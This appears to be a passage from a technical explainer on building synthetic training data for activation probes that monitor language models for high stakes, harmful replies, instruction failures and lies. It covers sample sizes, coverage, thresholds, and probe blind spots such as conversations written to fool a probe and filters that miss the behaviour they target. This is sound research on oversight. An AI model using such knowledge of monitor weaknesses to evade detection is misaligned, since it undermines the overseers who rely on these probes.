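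Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples in their misaligned-opinions data by latent and looked for the groups that most influenced an answer about taking revenge. Ordinary influence functions picked out groups about legal terms, tax relief and food. Influence functions that used a persona vector picked out groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, mostly from the misaligned half of the data. Removing whole groups and retraining also changed the evil score more when they had used the persona vector to choose the groups.

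This result is stronger evidence for the persona vector than for the autoencoder, because both methods used the same groups. Kowal and colleagues chose an autoencoder because it was fast and simple, and they don't claim that it groups data better than clustering activations or text embeddings. A language model could also read the examples and list their themes, but this would cost more per example.

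## How to build the data a probe learns from

A probe needs its own training data before it can select data for a model, and the forced-opposite questions showed how much depends on that training data. But real examples of many behaviors people most want to detect are scarce. A well-behaved model rarely deceives anyone or helps with a crime, and somebody has to find and label the few cases where it does. Researchers therefore usually ask a language model to write the examples.

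### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment or investments. When they simply asked GPT-4o for examples, the results relied too much on a few telltale words, so they split the work into three steps:

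1. GPT-4o writes pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and type of user. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, while another class is losing interest in its compost bin.
2. For each pair, GPT-4o writes two messages that are as similar as the situations allow. Tone, length, style and language vary from pair to pair.
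3. GPT-4o rates the stakes of each message from 1 to 10 and gives its confidence. The researchers discard messages with middling ratings or low confidence, as well as those dominated by telltale words.

This gave about 8,000 messages. A classifier that only counts words still labeled 88.9% of the training data correctly. "Crisis" and "emergency" predicted high stakes, and "delightful" and "whiskers" predicted low stakes.

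McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical reports, tool calls and social media posts about mental health. The average AUROC was about 0.916, compared with over 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. Asking Llama to rate the conversations gave 0.929 but took millions of times as much computation. The word-counting classifier did much worse than the probe on the outside data, so the probe had learned more than telltale words. But it still relied on them. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

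At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues think neither is good enough to act on directly, but they think a probe could be used to select conversations for a closer look.

Further training on just 32 real, labelled conversations from the target dataset clearly improved the probes, and with more conversations the probes outperformed the prompted Llama. Training on synthetic data first still helped when 256 real examples were available.

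### How many examples a probe needs

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations from either a general prompt, which defines the concept and gives one example, or a detailed prompt, which also describes the kinds of conversation in the test data. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations and tested them on 14 evaluation sets with 6,462 conversations in total.

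The table gives the AUROC for probes on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, averaged over the four generators.

| Concept | 10 examples | 80 | 170 | 590 | 590, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.804 | 0.917 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.877 |
| Harmful | 0.639 | 0.862 | 0.885 | 0.891 | 0.887 |
| Instruction | 0.587 | 0.706 | 0.749 | 0.841 | 0.712 |

To compare how quickly these curves rise, Checkervarty fitted each one with

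A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)),

where n is the number of examples, L is the starting AUROC, U is the level the curve is heading towards, and k sets how steeply it rises. When n = m, the denominator is 2, so the probe has made half of its possible gain. The number m is the half-gain size. Its median was 22 examples for high-stakes, 22 for harmful and 164 for instruction.

Suppose two curves rise from 0.5 towards 0.9, with k = 1. After 80 examples, the one with m = 22 is at 0.81 and the one with m = 164 is at 0.63. The half-gain size m doesn't measure how good the finished probe is, because a curve that rises quickly from 0.5 to only 0.6 also has a small m.

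The evaluation set explained 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size, mostly because different sets test different concepts. The generator, the type of prompt and the probed model together explained less than 10%. The results were broadly similar for three smaller models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, although probes on the smallest hardly learned to detect instruction following.

These results come from one independent author's preprint, and many of the estimates are rough. For a third of the curves with a measurable gain, the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten. The small numbers may also be optimistic, because Checkervarty used real data to decide when to stop training, which someone with only synthetic data can't do. The real data consisted of 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations per concept, from the same sources as the evaluation sets.

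### How far one kind of conversation covers another

The instruction concept had six evaluation sets and the other two had four each, so a probe might need more examples for instruction simply because it has more kinds of conversation to learn. To check this, Checkervarty labelled each synthetic example with the evaluation set it resembled. For each set, one probe learned only from examples of the matching kind, another from all kinds, and a third from every kind except the matching one.

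| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, matching kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Median ratio of mixed to matching | 1.2 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Share of the gain without the matching kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |

The ratio would be one if examples of different kinds were interchangeable, and about six for instruction and four for the other two if examples of one kind were useless for every other kind. For high-stakes, the ratio is close to one, although its four kinds look very different (chatbot conversations, clinical documents, doctor–patient dialogues and tool calls). For instruction, it is close to six. The instruction kinds include refusing a harmless request, giving the stereotyped answer, and answering the previous question again. A probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusals was near chance on all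 the other kinds.

Checkervarty attributes 79% of the difference in half-gain size between instruction and the other concepts to this lack of coverage. The figure is 66% with real examples instead of synthetic ones. Deception may have the same problem, since probes trained on one kind of lie often fail on another, but Checkervarty didn't test this.

The directions don't explain the difference, because the differences in means for the various kinds were about equally close to perpendicular for all three concepts. Two nearly perpendicular directions can still have enough in common for a probe to transfer. Suppose one kind of high-stakes conversation shifts the activation by (3, 10, 0) and another by (3, 0, 10). The cosine between these shifts is only 0.08, but the second shift still raises the score of a unit-length probe along the first by 0.86. If scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation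 of 0.3, the AUROC is about 0.98.

Earlier work had already supported training on many datasets. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a truthfulness probe on a single dataset. Its accuracy was 82% on that dataset but 54% on eight others, where guessing would give 50%. Training on over 40 datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%, and ten examples per dataset worked nearly as well as 800. Liu and colleagues took this as support for one direction that works across tasks. Checkervarty's results suggest that how much additional datasets help depends on the concept.

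### A worked budget

A researcher can measure coverage before seeing any real traffic. Suppose a concept includes five kinds of conversation, so K = 5.

1. Have a language model write examples of each kind, half of them positive and half negative.
2. Train a probe on one kind and measure its AUROC on the other four. Repeat this for each kind. If the five results are 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.81, the median, T, is 0.70.
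3. Estimate how many times more examples a mixed set needs than a set of one kind: R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T) = 1 + 2 × 4 × 0.30 = 3.4.
4. Multiply by the half-gain size for a single kind. Checkervarty's medians are 7 to 11 for synthetic examples, so we can use 10. The mixed set then has a half-gain size of 34.
5. Decide how much of the possible gain is enough. If k = 1, four fifths of it takes four times the half-gain size, or 136 examples. This is about 27 of each kind.

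With T = 0.95, the same calculation gives 56 examples, or about 11 of each kind. With T = 0.5, which means no carry-over, it gives 200, or 40 of each kind.

The formula for R is linear in T, running from R = K at T = 0.5 to R = 1 at T = 1. It came within a factor of two of the measured ratio for 12 of 14 evaluation sets on real examples, but for only 8 of 13 on synthetic examples. For instruction, it gave a median of 3.0 when the measured median was 6.3, because probes transferred better between synthetic kinds than between real ones. Doubling the budget would therefore be sensible if T comes only from synthetic data.

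Dividing the examples equally among the kinds is also sensible, because although T was lower for concepts that needed more data, within the instruction concept it was almost unrelated to which kinds needed more. Checkervarty's list of kinds came from the evaluation sets. A researcher who has to guess the kinds may leave one out, and the calculation can't detect the omission.

A larger dataset doesn't make up for unrealistic examples. With synthetic examples of the matching kind, scores levelled off at a median of 0.84 for instruction and about 0.95 for the other concepts, while real examples raised them to 0.99 or 1.00. Once scores level off, better descriptions or a few real conversations are likely to help more than another thousand synthetic ones.

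### How the examples are generated

Checkervarty also summarises *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch, Dower and colleagues, 2026). The study found that the effect of the generation strategy varies greatly between behaviours and is largest when a behaviour depends on the intent behind a response rather than on its surface form. It also concluded that a probe may need much more diverse training data to work in a new domain.

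Kirch and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the finding that the generator hardly affects the half-gain size, but Checkervarty's results for instruction are closer to theirs. Among the instruction sets, the generator explained 22–25% of the variation in half-gain size, about as much as the evaluation set did. The generator also affected AUROC more for instruction than for high-stakes. With 590 examples and the detailed prompt, AUROC ranged from 0.710 to 0.932 across generators for instruction, and from 0.926 to 0.948 for high-stakes. Both studies suggest that the method of generation matters more for some concepts than for others, and that diverse data often helps.

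Using several generators isn't a reliable way to get diversity. Combining small sets from all four generators raised the AUROC for high-stakes from 0.838 to 0.939 but made little difference for harmful. For instruction, the combined set did worse than Llama's examples alone on four of the six evaluation sets. The best generator can also depend on the number of examples. For instruction, Llama's data was better than DeepSeek's at 80 examples but worse at 590.

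### Pairs that share a context

If every prompt in a dataset appears twice, once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, a probe that responds only to the prompt gives both versions the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A probe has to use the reply to do better. Checkervarty built nine of the ten evaluation sets for "harmful" and "instruction" this way.

The exception is a dataset that contrasts ordinary conversations with attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. Probes trained on synthetic data averaged 0.736 on it, compared with at least 0.929 on the other three harmful sets. A probe trained on real examples from the same source scored almost 1, probably because the prompts reveal the label, so a probe can succeed by recognising dangerous topics. When a language model checked the labels, it rejected about a sixth of them, mostly because they described the user's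 request instead of the reply.

A quick check is to train a classifier to predict the labels from the prompts alone. If the concept is a property of the reply, the classifier should do no better than chance on new prompts. The same check would expose a lie dataset in which every false answer follows an instruction to lie.

Using pairs doesn't remove clues in the reply itself. In one of the instruction sets, every bad reply is a standard refusal, so a probe can learn to detect refusals. Adding prompts in which the user asks the model to decline would make refusal the right answer in some cases. Forced-opposite questions use the same principle.

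For a concept like high-stakes, the prompt has to predict the label because the stakes depend on the situation, so the best option is to vary everything else. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one language, tone, length or style, tested them on others, and found no significant loss of accuracy. Removing examples with telltale words may not help much. Checkervarty tried such a filter on 43 training sets, and the average AUROC changed by −0.0001.

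### Responses the model wrote itself

A monitor reads activations while the model writes its own responses, so on-policy examples, which the model generates itself, best match what the monitor will see. They also help keep likelihood from becoming a confounder. If a researcher writes the lies but the model writes the honest answers, the probe can learn to detect text the model was unlikely to write instead of dishonesty.

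On-policy examples of rare behaviours are hard to get. A researcher can instruct the model to lie, but the probe may then detect the instruction instead of the lie. Deleting the instruction before recording the activations removes this clue, but the model then processes a response it probably would not have given without the instruction.

When off-policy text is unavoidable, both classes should be off-policy to the same degree. For example, another model could write both the honest and the deceptive replies. The researcher can then check that the probed model assigns similar probabilities to both. Checkervarty's generators wrote both classes, so those experiments come close to this, but they don't show how much on-policy data would have helped.

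### Thresholds and test sets

The best threshold for a classifier can vary a lot between datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts and found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. The high-stakes probes mostly underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o's ratings, by amounts that differed between datasets. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) proposes testing this directly by choosing a threshold that gives the desired false alarm rate on one set of harmless examples and measuring the actual rate on another.

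The safest choice is to set the threshold on the traffic the probe will monitor. If positives are rare, this requires almost no labels. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful and the threshold flags the 1,000 highest-scoring ones. Between 900 and 1,000 of the flagged conversations are harmless, so the false alarm rate is between 0.9% and 1.0%. Measuring how many harmful conversations the probe misses still requires labelled examples.

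The test set should come from a different process than the training set. A language model repeats patterns, such as making every dangerous situation sound urgent, and these appear in both the training and test examples it writes. Testing the high-stakes probes on held-out synthetic data would have given an AUROC above 0.99 and hidden the fall to 0.916 on other data. For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues also chose thresholds on data that differed from the test data. The ordinary prompts in their validation set had nothing to do with coding, while those in the test set were all about coding.

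Information can also leak from the test set through the person or model that writes the prompts. In one of Checkervarty's experiments, Claude Opus 5 read the evaluation conversations before writing instructions for the generator. The resulting scores show how well a generator can imitate a known dataset, but not how well the probe would do on unfamiliar traffic.

Labels need the same independence. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data for the high-stakes probes. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may therefore have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. When they labelled 20 examples from each outside dataset themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o about 87% of the time and with each other about 78% of the time. This agreement is reassuring, but the human labellers were contributors to the project.

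### When a probe selects data for its successor

A more serious circularity arises when a probe chooses the examples that train or test the next probe. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 lies, 600 of one kind and 400 of another. The old probe catches 95% of the first kind and 10% of the second, so it selects 570 of the first and 40 of the second. The second kind's share of the lies falls from 40% to under 7%.

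A new probe trained on this selection has few examples of the second kind to learn from. If it catches every lie of the first kind and none of the second, it will catch 93% of the lies in the selected data but only 60% of those in the full dataset. Repeating the process makes the selected data look cleaner each time, while the second kind disappears from it.

When a probe filters training data, the bad examples that remain are the ones it missed. If a model learns from them, the same probe is likely to miss the resulting behaviour too, so a low score from that probe after training is weak evidence that the filter worked.

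Retraining a probe on its own errors can avoid this if something else supplies the labels. Checkervarty had language models write conversations meant to fool a probe, while GPT-5.1 labelled each one independently. If the probe disagreed with GPT-5.1's label, the conversation went into the training data along with a slightly edited version that had the opposite label. Over ten rounds, with a description of the evaluation conversations available, this raised AUROC by 0.12 for instruction, 0.05 for high-stakes and less than 0.01 for harmful. None of these probes beat the best one trained on ordinary synthetic data. Any labelling mistakes by GPT-5.1 would also have entered the training data.

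A simple safeguard is for someone to label a random sample of the examples the old probe did not flag, without seeing the probe's scores. If 1% of the unflagged examples were lies, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Any lies in the sample are especially valuable as training data, because the old probe would never have selected them.
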